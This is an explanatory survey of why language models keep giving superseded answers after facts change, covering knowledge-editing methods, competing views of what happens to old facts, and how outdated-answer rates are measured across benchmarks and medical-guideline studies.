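# Why language models keep giving superseded answers after a fact has changed, and how outdated-answer rates are measured

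## Changed facts and how a language model is updated

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, from which it learns facts such as who runs a company, who governs a country, or how many people live in a city. When a fact changes, the model can keep giving the old answer, and supplying the correct fact does not always fix this. Researchers have been measuring how often old answers persist for several years, but they still disagree about the cause.

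Apple (2026) announced in April that John Ternus, then its head of hardware engineering, would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive on September 1. He took over that day, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). If someone now asks a language model who runs Apple, it may name Cook for any of three different reasons.

A model's training data may end before a fact changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows that the AI company still offers a model whose training data ends in January 2026, three months before Apple's announcement. Without a web search, Cook is the best answer such a model can give. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, so their training text can describe Ternus as the next chief executive but not as the present one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry,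 Heakl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can repeat an outdated answer with confidence, so a check for low confidence will miss the error. Developers can instruct a model to warn users that its answer may be outdated. The standing instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tell the model to answer questions about current officeholders from its latest information, add this warning, and point the user to web search.

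A model may also give the old answer after being trained on the new one. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, call this reversion and attribute it to the strength of what the model learned first. Their running example is "Who is the CEO of Amazon?", with Jeff Bezos as the outdated answer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model trained on the invented fact that Japan's official language is Swedish. When asked for the official language of the country where *Naruto*'s author holds citizenship, the model first produced Swedish in its written reasoning, then added that in reality the language was Japanese, and answered Japanese. Reversion seems almost sensible when the new fact is this absurd, which is a reason to be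 careful in interpreting any experiment that relies on invented facts.

In the remaining case, the prompt (the text the model receives along with the question) contains the new fact, but the model uses an older one. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle both text and images, includes a user whose favorite dip changes from hummus to spinach artichoke. When asked for the current favorite, one model answered hummus, which came from an earlier point in the same record. The old answer can also come from training. *KARLA* (2026) describes a system that lets a model look up facts in an external database. In some of its failures, the model retrieved the changed value but then gave the answer it had memorized.

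A model that lacks a new fact can be given it. It is harder to explain why a model that already has the new fact, from its training or in its prompt, still gives the old one. Users can't tell the two cases apart, because they see the same old answer, Cook's name, in both. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by asking each question twice, once plainly ("Who is the...") and once with a date ("As of 2024, who was the..."). If adding the date makes the newer name probable, the model already had the fact. If the name remains improbable, they count the fact as absent and exclude it.

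The *old answer* is the one that was correct, or that the model gave, before the fact changed, and the *new answer* is the one the update should produce. An *update* is any way of giving a model a changed fact, including text in the prompt. An *edit* is an update that alters the model's weights to change chosen facts.

### From a question to an answer

Much of this research treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this triple as (s, r, o). For Apple, the triple was (Apple, chief executive, Tim Cook) until the end of August and has been (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus) since then. Only the object changes, so an experimenter can easily ask one question and check whether the model gives the old answer or the new one.

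Researchers often test updates with invented changes. Meng and colleagues, for example, edited a model to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. An invented answer will have appeared rarely, if at all, in the model's training data, so if the model gives that answer, researchers can attribute it to the update. However, an invented fact conflicts with much else the model has learned, while a real change, such as a new chief executive, mostly does not.

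The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps no list of triples. At each step it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole name is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose that after the words "The chief executive of Apple is" a model gives Tim Cook a probability of 0.6 and John Ternus 0.2. The *margin* is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, here ln 0.2 − ln 0.6, or about −1.1. When the margin is negative, the old answer is more probable. The margin is more informative than the answer alone because it also measures how far apart the two probabilities are. Cook is more probable at both −0.1 and −10, but at −0.1 a small change in the probabilities would be enough to put Ternus ahead.

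These probabilities come out of a long calculation. Its fixed numbers are the *weights*, typically billions of them, which training adjusts and in which the model holds whatever it has retained from its training text. The calculation runs through a stack of *layers*, between 28 and 32 in the four models that Hossain and colleagues examined. For each token the model carries along a vector, a long row of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Inside a layer, *attention* brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a *feed-forward* network, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's vector on its own. In a simplified form of the notation of Meng and colleagues, the vector for one token after layer l is

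h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a is what attention contributes and m is what the MLP contributes. The plus signs matter. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, stresses that each component's output joins the running vector and does not take its place. Something that one layer has added therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and a later layer can also drown it out by adding something larger.

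Facts seem to come mainly from the MLPs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), attention mostly moves and combines information between tokens, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized example in which the next word in a sentence about Michael Jordan is "basketball". An attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer) carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP layers there combine the two names into one person and retrieve the association with basketball. A second attention head then carries that association to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

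When researchers disable one layer of a model, later layers partly make up for the loss. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that a model can reach the same fact by several routes. If so, it is surprising that rewriting one layer can change a fact, and their study starts from that puzzle.

### How an update reaches the model

The most direct way to update a model is continued training, in which developers train the finished model further on newer text. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) did this month by month in *Carpe Diem*. They started with a small model of 737 million weights, trained on all of Wikipedia as it stood in February 2023. For each month from March to August, they trained it on passages that Wikipedia's editors had changed, with names and dates blanked out for the model to fill in. One edit changed where Alaska would rank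 by size if it were a country, from 16th to 17th. Kim and colleagues distinguish new knowledge, which contradicts nothing earlier, from updated knowledge, which makes something earlier false. For March, they had 29,680 test questions about new knowledge and 7,293 about updated knowledge. Only updated knowledge can leave an outdated answer behind, so a test that mixes the two will make a model look more current than it is if the model learns new facts more easily than it corrects old ones.

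Training every weight is expensive, so many developers train a small adapter instead. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product the model adds to an existing weight matrix. A square matrix 4,096 numbers wide holds about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 4, the rank that Kim and colleagues chose, needs only 32,768 numbers to modify it. Nguyen and colleagues write the updated model as θ + φ, the old weights plus the adapter, and they train the same adapter again each time a fact changes. Removing the adapter restores the old model, including its old answer, Cook. This doesn't show whether the combined model still holds the old fact, since an adapter could in principle cancel the weights that carry it.

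To change a chosen fact with a locate-and-edit method, researchers first look for the layers that seem to hold it, then compute a change to the weights there. In ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), Meng and colleagues alter a single MLP matrix so that the model associates "Space Needle" with Paris, while disturbing the matrix's other associations as little as possible. The later MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once; Holmov and colleagues used it to edit 1,000. Other editors, such as MEND, train a second network to predict the weight changes. All of these methods are quick compared with retraining, and they usually work from a short statement of the fact, without the surrounding text in which it would normally appear.

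Synthetic document finetuning supplies that surrounding text in bulk. A language model writes many documents, such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts, that all treat the chosen fact as true, and developers train the target model on them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a similar controlled experiment. The researchers trained models on made-up facts and, at a set point, changed the answer in every paraphrase of a fact in the training data. The models almost stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to judge whether a stated answer was correct, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. The researchers consider this unsurprising because nothing in the rewritten data marked the old answer as false. Ordinary news has the same gap, since an October article that calls Ternus the chief executive of Apple need not mention that Cook no longer is.

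The last route leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact into the prompt. In *retrieval*, a search system finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The system that Kim and colleagues tested turns the question and the passages into vectors and picks the passage whose vector matches best. In a conversation, the user may mention the change. An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, may keep notes between sessions, and if nobody deletes outdated entries, the prompt can contain both the old fact and the new one. Developers also use this route, as in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes from Anthropic's instructions for its model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Both events came after the end of Opus 5's training data, "so Claude knows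 about them only from this notice".

Text in the prompt is easy to correct, but it affects the model's answers only while it is there, and it doesn't erase what the model learned in training. The issue with prompts is which source the model follows when the text disagrees with what it learned, or when two passages in the prompt disagree.

### Three views of what happens to the old fact

It is much less clear what happens to the old fact when an update changes the weights. The replacement view, which guided the design of ROME, is that the update overwrites the old object with the new one. Holmov and colleagues argue for the suppression view, that the old fact stays in the weights and the edit adds a signal strong enough to keep it out of the output. Hossain and colleagues defend a competition view for facts that changed within a model's original training text. On this view, the model stores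 both answers, and an update only changes how strongly the model favors each one.

All three are compatible with a successful update, after which the model names Ternus. They differ on what could make it name Cook again. If the edit replaced Cook's name, the model should give it again only if someone retrains the model on it. If the edit only suppresses the name, disabling the suppressing mechanism should restore it without any new training on Apple, and might also restore many other old facts. If the two names compete, small things could change the answer, such as a date in the question, a different wording, or later training on an unrelated subject.

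## How outdated-answer rates are calculated

To test these views, researchers count how often an updated model still gives the old answer. They choose facts that have changed, confirm that the model knew the old answers, apply the update, ask the model about each fact, and sort its replies. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result, sometimes more than tenfold.

### From a changed fact to a sorted reply

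Researchers often find changed facts by comparing dated versions of a source. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, two monthly versions of an edited Wikipedia passage and had it write one question with two answers, one outdated and one updated. They used the same model to discard pairs whose answers differed only in form, such as "28" and "Twenty-Eight", and pairs that the passage did not support. Some remaining pairs don't reflect a real change. Alaska's size did not change in early 2023, so its move from 16th to 17th place was presumably a correction, and the "outdated" answer was never true.

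Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, is a convenient source because many of its entries carry start and end dates. Elbadry and colleagues used these dated entries to build a set of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Different models have training data that ends at different times, so they labeled separately for each model which facts had changed since its data ended.

The next step is to confirm that the model gave the old answer before the update. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, kept a fact only if the unedited model's reply exactly matched the recorded answer. Without such a check, if the old answer doesn't appear after the update, the update may have worked or the model may never have given that answer.

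After the update, the experimenter asks about each fact and sorts the replies into new answers, old answers, other answers, and no answer. For Apple's CEO, "John Ternus" is new, "Tim Cook" is old, "Jeff Bezos" is other, and "I don't know" is no answer. The experimenter also needs a rule for classifying less simple replies. "John Ternus, who took over from Tim Cook" contains both names but is clearly a new answer, while "Tim Cook, though this may have changed" is an old answer with a warning.

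Many studies report only accuracy, the share of answers that are current, and leave out what the model said when it was wrong. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) sorted the replies of 24 models, all now old, into correct, outdated (once true) and irrelevant (never true). Bloom and OLMo 7B were each correct on 35% of the facts, but Bloom gave outdated answers to 49% and irrelevant answers to 16%, while OLMo 7B gave outdated answers to 36% and irrelevant answers to 29%. Outdated answers therefore made up about three-quarters of Bloom's errors and just over half of OLMo 7B's.

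### One set of replies, four rates

Even after sorting, the replies don't give a single rate. Take an invented case in which researchers update a model on 200 changed facts and ask one question about each. The model gives 120 new answers, 40 old ones, 25 other answers and 15 refusals, so its accuracy is 60%. Before the update, it knew the old answer for 150 of the facts, and 38 of its 40 old answers concern those. Its outdated-answer rate depends on the denominator:

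| Denominator | Old answers | Outdated-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 questions | 40 | 20% |
| The 185 questions that the model answered | 40 | 21.6% |
| The 160 replies that were either old or new | 40 | 25% |
| The 150 facts whose old answer the model knew | 38 | 25.3% |

All four rates are correct, but they have different uses. The 20% is useful for estimating how often users will get an outdated reply, but this measure favors models that refuse a lot. If another model refused 100 of the 200 questions and gave 30 old answers, its rate would be 15% of all questions but 30% of those it answered. The 25% comes from comparing the old answer directly with the new one, ignoring everything else the model might say.

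The 25.3% rate is the most useful for judging an update, because a model can only revert to an answer it had before. Old answers can also appear outside the 150, as two did here, because the check beforehand isn't perfect. A model can fail to produce a fact when first asked and produce it later, or it can guess the old answer.

Sampling error affects the rate here about as much as the choice of denominator does. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14.5% to 25.5%, which includes all four figures in the table.

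### Measures that compare probabilities

Some measures compare the probabilities the model gives to the new and old answers, so they don't need a reply. One is the margin, which for a question q is ln P(new | q) − ln P(old | q). Nguyen and colleagues call a later update a *fallback* if it brings a positive margin back to zero or below.

The wording of a prompt can change the sign of the margin. Suppose an updated model, asked "Who runs Apple?", gives the new answer a probability of 0.30 and the old one 0.20. The margin is ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41. When the same model is given "The chief executive of Apple is" to complete, it gives the new answer 0.22 and the old one 0.28, for a margin of about −0.24. An experimenter who used only one of these prompts would report a success or a failure depending on which one they chose. The average of the two margins is about +0.08, which looks like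 a weak success and hides the disagreement.

ROME's developers also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 invented changes that many later studies use. Their *efficacy score* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one:

ES = (1/N) Σ 1{P(new | q) > P(old | q)}

Here N is the number of edits, and 1{...} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. (Xie and colleagues' appendix prints this formula with the two answers swapped, which, read literally, would turn their near-perfect scores into near-total failures.) A high efficacy score is easy to get, because an edit counts as a success if it gives the new answer a probability of 2% and leaves the old one at 1%, even though the model will nearly always say something else.

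Two other measures make the same comparison under harder conditions. Xie and colleagues put a prefix in front of the question that brings up the old answer: a short Wikipedia summary about it, the answer itself repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Their measure OP is the share of cases in which the old answer is then more probable than the new one:

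OP = (1/N) Σ 1{P(old | prefix + q) > P(new | prefix + q)}

Holmov and colleagues leave the question alone and change the model. They disable a small part of the edited weights and measure the *reversal success rate*, the share of cases in which the old answer then comes out ahead:

RSR = (1/N) Σ 1{P(old | q) − P(new | q) > 0}

An edited model's reversal success rate with nothing disabled is 100% minus its efficacy score, apart from ties. Holmov and colleagues tested two editing methods on three models and report a starting rate of 1.7% or less in five of the six combinations and 7.2% in the other, so they can attribute most of any later rise to the weights they disabled. They also use a stricter check, *top-1 overlap*, the share of cases in which the altered model's most probable prediction matches the unedited model's.

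### Measures that use the words of the reply

Users see words and not probabilities, so other measures start from what the model writes. Kim and colleagues convert each reply to lowercase, remove punctuation, and compare it with both recorded answers. This gives two exact-match scores:

EM(old) = (1/N) Σ 1{reply = old answer}

EM(new) = (1/N) Σ 1{reply = new answer}

The two scores may not add up to 100%, because some responses are refusals, other answers, or correct answers in a form that the comparison missed.

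Kim and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If p is the share of the reply's words that occur in the recorded answer, and r is the share of the recorded answer's words that occur in the reply, then F1 = 2pr/(p + r). "Tim Burton" scores 0.5 against "Tim Cook", although it names a different person. The problem is worse when the old and new answers are similar. A model that correctly replies "17th largest country" scores two-thirds against the outdated "16th largest country". Correct replies can therefore raise the F1 score for outdated answers, so the score does not measure how often a model gives them.

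The measure OM of Xie and colleagues uses the same prefixes as OP but looks at the reply:

OM = (1/N) Σ 1{reply to (prefix + q) = old answer}

OM is usually somewhat lower than OP, because a model can assign a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one and still output a third answer.

*Old knowledge retention*, from Nguyen and colleagues, is the share of paraphrased questions to which a model still gives the old answer after one round of updating. The paraphrases matter because a model can learn to give the new answer to the exact wording used in the update but revert to the old one when the question is worded differently. This rate, too, depends heavily on the denominator. After LoRA training on CounterFact, a small Qwen model gave the old answer on 9.81% of the paraphrases and the new one on only 25.29%, so old answers made up about 28% of the replies that gave either the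 old or the new answer. A companion measure, *old knowledge activation*, is the share of cases in which an old answer that seemed to be gone comes back after the model learns other facts.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge*, count tokens instead of replies. They study questions that depend on an edited fact without asking for it directly. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, the question "Which country is the Eiffel Tower located in?" should get the answer England, and "France" is outdated. Their *outdated error* is the share of the edited model's tokens that also occur in the unedited model's reply, leaving out any token that belongs to the correct answer:

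OE = (1/m) Σ 1{token t is in the old reply and not in the correct answer}

The sum runs over the m tokens of the edited model's reply. Removing the correct answer's tokens avoids F1's overlap problem, but the length of the reply still affects the score. For example, if each word is one token and the unedited model said "It is in France", the edited model's outdated error is 100% if it replies "France". If it replies "The tower is in France", the error is 60% because three of the five words match, even though the answer is just as wrong and "is" and "in" are not outdated.

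The outdated error is measured against the unedited model's answer, whether or not that answer was true, so repeating an earlier mistake also raises it. Sun and colleagues separately count tokens from the edited fact itself. This count detects cases where a model answers "London" when asked for the country, which is neither the old answer nor the new one.

### How the form of the question and the scoring change the rate

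In a forced choice, the experimenter offers only the old and the new answer and counts the more probable one as the model's choice. In a free answer, the model can say anything. Kim and colleagues used both methods, and models that picked the outdated answer about half the time in the forced choice gave it in only 2% to 3% of their free answers, measured by exact match. The forced choice has no option for "other" or "I don't know", so a model that has learned neither answer still has to pick one, and its choices will split roughly evenly. Kim and colleagues also score each answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which puts longer names at a disadvantage because each additional token can only lower the total.

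Researchers who score edits have often given the model more help than any user would. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure called *teacher forcing*, in which the experimenter replaces each token the model produces with the correct one before the model predicts the next. Suppose the correct answer is "John Ternus", each name is one token, and the model would answer "Tim Cook" on its own. It gets no credit for "Tim", but the experimenter then replaces "Tim" with "John", the model continues with "Ternus", and it gets half marks.

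The usual procedure also cuts the reply off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors. When Yang and colleagues let edited models write freely and stop on their own, and had a model judge the replies, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5% on questions from ordinary question-answering tests. On CounterFact it fell from 96.5% to 55.7%. Success with the GRACE method dropped below 5%, mainly because its models gave the correct answer and then wrote something false. Yang and colleagues score each reply only as right or wrong, so their figures measure how much editing studies had overstated success but not how many failures were old answers.

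When a model answers in free text, scoring requires recognizing the answer within the reply. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. A string match that requires the reply to begin with "Boeing" rejects "the Boeing Company", although both name the same firm. A looser search for the old name anywhere in the reply would wrongly count "Tim Cook stepped down" as an outdated answer.

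Many researchers now have another language model judge the reply. This judge can recognize "the Boeing Company", but it makes its own errors. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most editing tests ask for an answer of fewer than five tokens, while common setups let the model write up to 512. It argues that judging such long replies introduces considerable bias.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports an unusually careful check of a judge that sorts replies into timely, superseded and unclear. On 840 medical answers, the judge and a second judge from another model family had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Two doctoral students who labeled 200 replies from four fields agreed on only 76%, for a kappa of 0.62. After the researchers had the students' disagreements resolved, the judge matched the final labels on 185 of the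 200 replies, or 92.5%. The two models agreed more closely than the two students did, possibly because the models make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. An error rate of 7.5% is tolerable when the outdated-answer rate is 40%, but in the invented case above it would mean 15 wrong labels among 200 replies. If all 15 errors went the same way, the true number of old answers could be as low as 25 or as high as 55.

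Changed facts are especially hard for judge models to grade because judges have training cutoffs too. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to questions with different ones and had thirteen judge models grade replies against the replacements. A judge that followed the new answer key would have been as accurate as before. On FreshQA, a question set that includes changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random name of the same type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible one. The judges' most common error was rejecting replies that matched the key. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer.

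A judge trained before September 2026 could therefore mark "John Ternus" wrong even when given "John Ternus" as the correct answer. This error makes an update look less successful than it was. For real changes, the error is probably closer to the smaller loss, since a real successor is usually plausible.

Newer judges may have less of this problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the tests by Lee and colleagues. However, *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the bias may grow in stronger models, based on a task that required the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the steepest loss of accuracy on that task when the prompt contradicted this knowledge. Grading is a different task, so the direct measurement by Lee and colleagues deserves more weight.

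### Missing baselines and selected failures

A rate measured after an update means little without the same rate from before it. On CounterFact, the unedited GPT-2 XL already assigned a higher probability to the invented answer than to the true one in about 22% of cases, so an efficacy score of 100% after editing is a gain of about 78 points. In Kim and colleagues' forced-choice test, the starting model, trained on Wikipedia only up to February 2023, already picked the later answer, from March, in 47% of cases. It can't have known many of the old answers well, so its choices after the update are weak evidence of whether old knowledge persisted.

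Some of the starting model's correct answers were easy to guess. One question was about the name of the railway station in Niimi where three lines meet, and the answer was Niimi station.

Researchers can also produce a high rate by selecting cases in which the old answer returns. Xie and colleagues did this to study what happens inside a model when that occurs. They edited facts with ROME, asked about them with the prefixes, and kept only the cases in which the old answer came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and combined the results into 1,011 cases from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE, another common test set. Because at least one editing method had already failed on every case, a method with an OM of 50% on this set could have a far lower OM on edits chosen at random. The 50% is therefore not the chance that any given edit will revert, though comparisons between methods are still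 informative.

### Invented and real changes

CounterFact consists of false statements, such as one that Google created the Apple A5 chip. Its builders wanted changes to which the model would assign a low probability, because earlier tests often used answers that already had a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. Invented changes are also easy to produce in any number, and their answer key never goes out of date.

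The disadvantage of invented changes is that, unlike most real ones, they conflict with much else the model has learned. Apple did create the A5, so an edited model that reverts to "Apple" is giving a correct answer. High reversion rates on invented changes may therefore overstate the problem for real ones, and should not be applied to real changes without testing.

Mousavi and colleagues tested editing on real changes. For each of four models, they collected between 41 and 60 facts on which its answers were outdated and tried to correct them. They scored each editing method by the harmonic mean of its success rates on the original questions and on paraphrases, which is low if either rate is low. ROME, whose scores on CounterFact were close to perfect, reached between 0% and 17%. MEMIT reached 83% on GPT-J and 77% on a Llama 2 model, but only 33% on GPT-2 and 0% on a Mistral model, which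 could no longer produce meaningful text after editing.

The experiment also differed in the number of edits, so the drop in score doesn't show that real facts are harder to edit. ROME changes one fact at a time, and its score fell as Mousavi and colleagues applied more edits to the same model. The extra edits alone could explain much of the drop. A fair comparison would make the same number of real and invented changes to the same model and score both in the same way.

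### Answer keys that go out of date

Unlike tests built on invented changes, tests built on real ones can become outdated because the facts can change again. For example, a test from 2012 might list Steve Jobs as Apple's old chief executive and Tim Cook as the new one. If someone used it today, it would count "Tim Cook" as the new answer and "John Ternus" as other, so the most current model would get the worst score.

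In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the answer keys of five widely used tests of factual knowledge are out of date. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for the current answers, and compared these with the answer keys and with the replies of eight models. All three of their measures use these time-sensitive questions as the denominator. The *dataset drift score* is the share of questions for which the key no longer matches the current answer. The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share for which the model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because it did not match the key. The *temporal alignment gap* is the share of replies that match the current answer minus the share that match the key, so a positive gap means the model is more up to date than the test.

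As of July 2025, the drift score ranged from 24.19% for Natural Questions to 63.78% for BoolQ, both published in 2019. One answer key still listed China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate, up to 24.06%. Seventy percent of the alignment gaps were positive.

These figures are probably too high. In a manual check of 105 questions, the search system found the right answer in 89.52% of cases, and each wrong result can make a valid key look outdated. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to accept because its questions call for yes or no, and nearly two-thirds of the answers are unlikely to have flipped since 2019. The models tested also overlap with the tools used to test them. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from the search results, and a Qwen model helped decide when to keep searching. These two models had the highest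 misleading rates, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to newer models being more up to date. Similarities in how the models answer could be part of the reason. Even if the true drift were half as large, a test with a fixed key would mark many current answers wrong.

*DyKnow* checks answers against Wikidata at the time of the test instead of against a fixed key. For each fact, Mousavi and colleagues retrieved the current answer and all earlier ones, with their dates. For the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's club, the list ran from Real Madrid (2009–2018) through Juventus (2018–2021) and Manchester United (2021–2022) to Al-Nassr (from 2023). Al-Nassr was scored as correct, any earlier club as outdated, and the Lakers, a basketball team, as irrelevant. The dates also show how old an outdated answer is, so Real Madrid is further behind than Juventus. From many such answers, the researchers could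 estimate which years a model's training data covered.

The study tested 24 models on 130 facts about 47 countries, 28 athletes and 23 organizations, asking about each fact in three wordings that didn't mention a date. A fact counted as correct if the model gave the current answer at least once, and as outdated if it never did but gave an earlier answer at least once. This rule is lenient, because a model that answered "Tim Cook" twice and "John Ternus" once would count as correct, although two users in three would get the old name. GPT-4, the best of the models, was outdated on 13% of the facts by this rule, so the share of facts for which it gave at least one outdated answer was 13% or higher.

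The method depends on Wikidata being complete and current, and Mousavi and colleagues had to remove subjects with missing entries by hand. The results also depend on when the researchers retrieved the reference answers from Wikidata, which in this case was December 18, 2023. If someone scored the same replies against Wikidata now, some that were correct then would count as outdated, even though the models hadn't changed. Two rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers used reference answers from the same date.

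## How often current models give superseded answers from memory

Medical societies publish dated revisions of their guidelines, so researchers can see which advice changed and when. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changed recommendations from 275 series of guidelines. They used GPT-5 to find the changes by comparing earlier and later versions, then to check each one in a second pass. GPT-5 also sorted the changes into 12 kinds, such as a new dose, a wider group of patients, or a recommendation missing from the earlier guideline.

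In one of the study's three conditions, the model gets only the topic and answers from memory. The main results come from a different condition, where the prompt contains the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The model then writes the updated recommendation, so these results measure how much old advice remains in its answer when it can read the correction. A model working from memory would probably do worse.

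### Old advice that survives a correction

The detailed analysis covers Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GPT-5 judging its replies. Of those replies, 90.8% reflected the change and 80.2% were clinically correct, but only 58.5% included every clinically important part of the revision. Common errors included leaving out a detail or an essential condition, misstating how strongly the guideline recommends something, and naming the wrong group of patients. Old advice accounted for a minority of the failures, and the judge found clinically meaningful old guidance in 5.9% of replies.

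It also marked 4.5% of replies as mixing old and new guidance in ways that don't fit together. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a test every two years from age 50 and now recommends it every year from age 45. A reply that recommends the test every two years from age 45 matches neither version. This kind of mixing can't happen when the question is who Apple's chief executive is, because the answer is a single name. For medical advice, a scheme that allows only "old", "new" and "other" would not show how often it happens.

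How often replies retained old content depended on the kind of revision. The rate was 10.7% when the strength or certainty of a recommendation changed, 10.6% when the guideline widened the group of patients, 9.2% when it narrowed the group, and 3.0% when it added a recommendation. Few replies retained old content, about 16 of 149 for strength or certainty and 16 of 541 for additions. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for the length and similarity of the texts and the years between versions, the odds of retaining old content were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength or certainty as for additions (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). Part of this difference arises because an added recommendation has no earlier version for the model to repeat.

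Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence lowered the rate of old content from 5.9% to 4.3% and the rate of mixed replies from 4.5% to 2.7%, but the share of complete replies rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Stronger models did better, but even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models in the study, reflected the change in 98.0% of its replies and fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Two physicians judged 300 of Qwen3-4B's replies, a sample that deliberately overrepresented some kinds of change. They found 144 replies incomplete and considered 61 of those clinically wrong.

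### Medical questions without documents

Zeng and colleagues started from a collection of guidelines that Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had assembled in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Guan and colleagues used it to write 721 multiple-choice questions, each about a difference between two versions of a guideline, and had 14 models answer them from memory. The five options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". They gave each model every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, because models tend to favor certain positions.

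GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 70.7% of cases and the outdated one in 15.1%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated one in 25.3%. The older GPT-4o had the lowest outdated rate, 7.6%, partly because it answered "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions. Among replies that gave either the current or the outdated recommendation, about 14% of GPT-4o's and 18% of GPT-5's were outdated, a smaller gap than in the overall rates.

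The questions named the year of the guideline, so a model that picked the outdated option had chosen the wrong edition. When Guan and colleagues changed the year to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated option correct, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for the current version. A general preference for old answers is hard to reconcile with this drop. The researchers suggest that training may have made the models forget older guidance. A model may also tend to give the same recommendation largely regardless of the year. In a separate test with every year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases.

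Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, studied medical conclusions that changed because of new research. They made 16,501 questions from the reviews of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence and often updates its conclusions. Each question had one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The verdict had changed over time for 512 questions. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children, but the 2019 update concluded that they may.

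Eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of these 512 questions. A model that guessed at random among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time. Favoring one verdict also affects the rate, even if the model remembers no reviews. The old verdict was "not enough information" in 237 cases, so a model that always gave this answer would have a rate of 46%, while one that always answered "supported" would have a rate of 30%. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models had memorized old conclusions, although the researchers did find many replies that referred to reviews and other studies dating back many years.

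### Changing facts compared with stable ones

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts that had changed and on facts from the same sources that had not, to check whether models might get the changed facts wrong just because the subject is difficult. Their test, evolveQA, uses dated announcements by the cloud services AWS and Azure and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. A typical question is how many AWS regions support Amazon Kendra, a search service. The recorded answer went from four to five to seven.

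Elbadry and colleagues tested 12 models and built a separate answer key for each, using only documents published before its training data ended. An outdated answer in this test was therefore already outdated when training ended. They call this "stale recall", as distinct from an answer that was right when training ended but became wrong later. For a model whose training data end in June 2026, naming Steve Jobs as Apple's CEO would be stale recall, while naming Tim Cook would be an answer that became wrong later.

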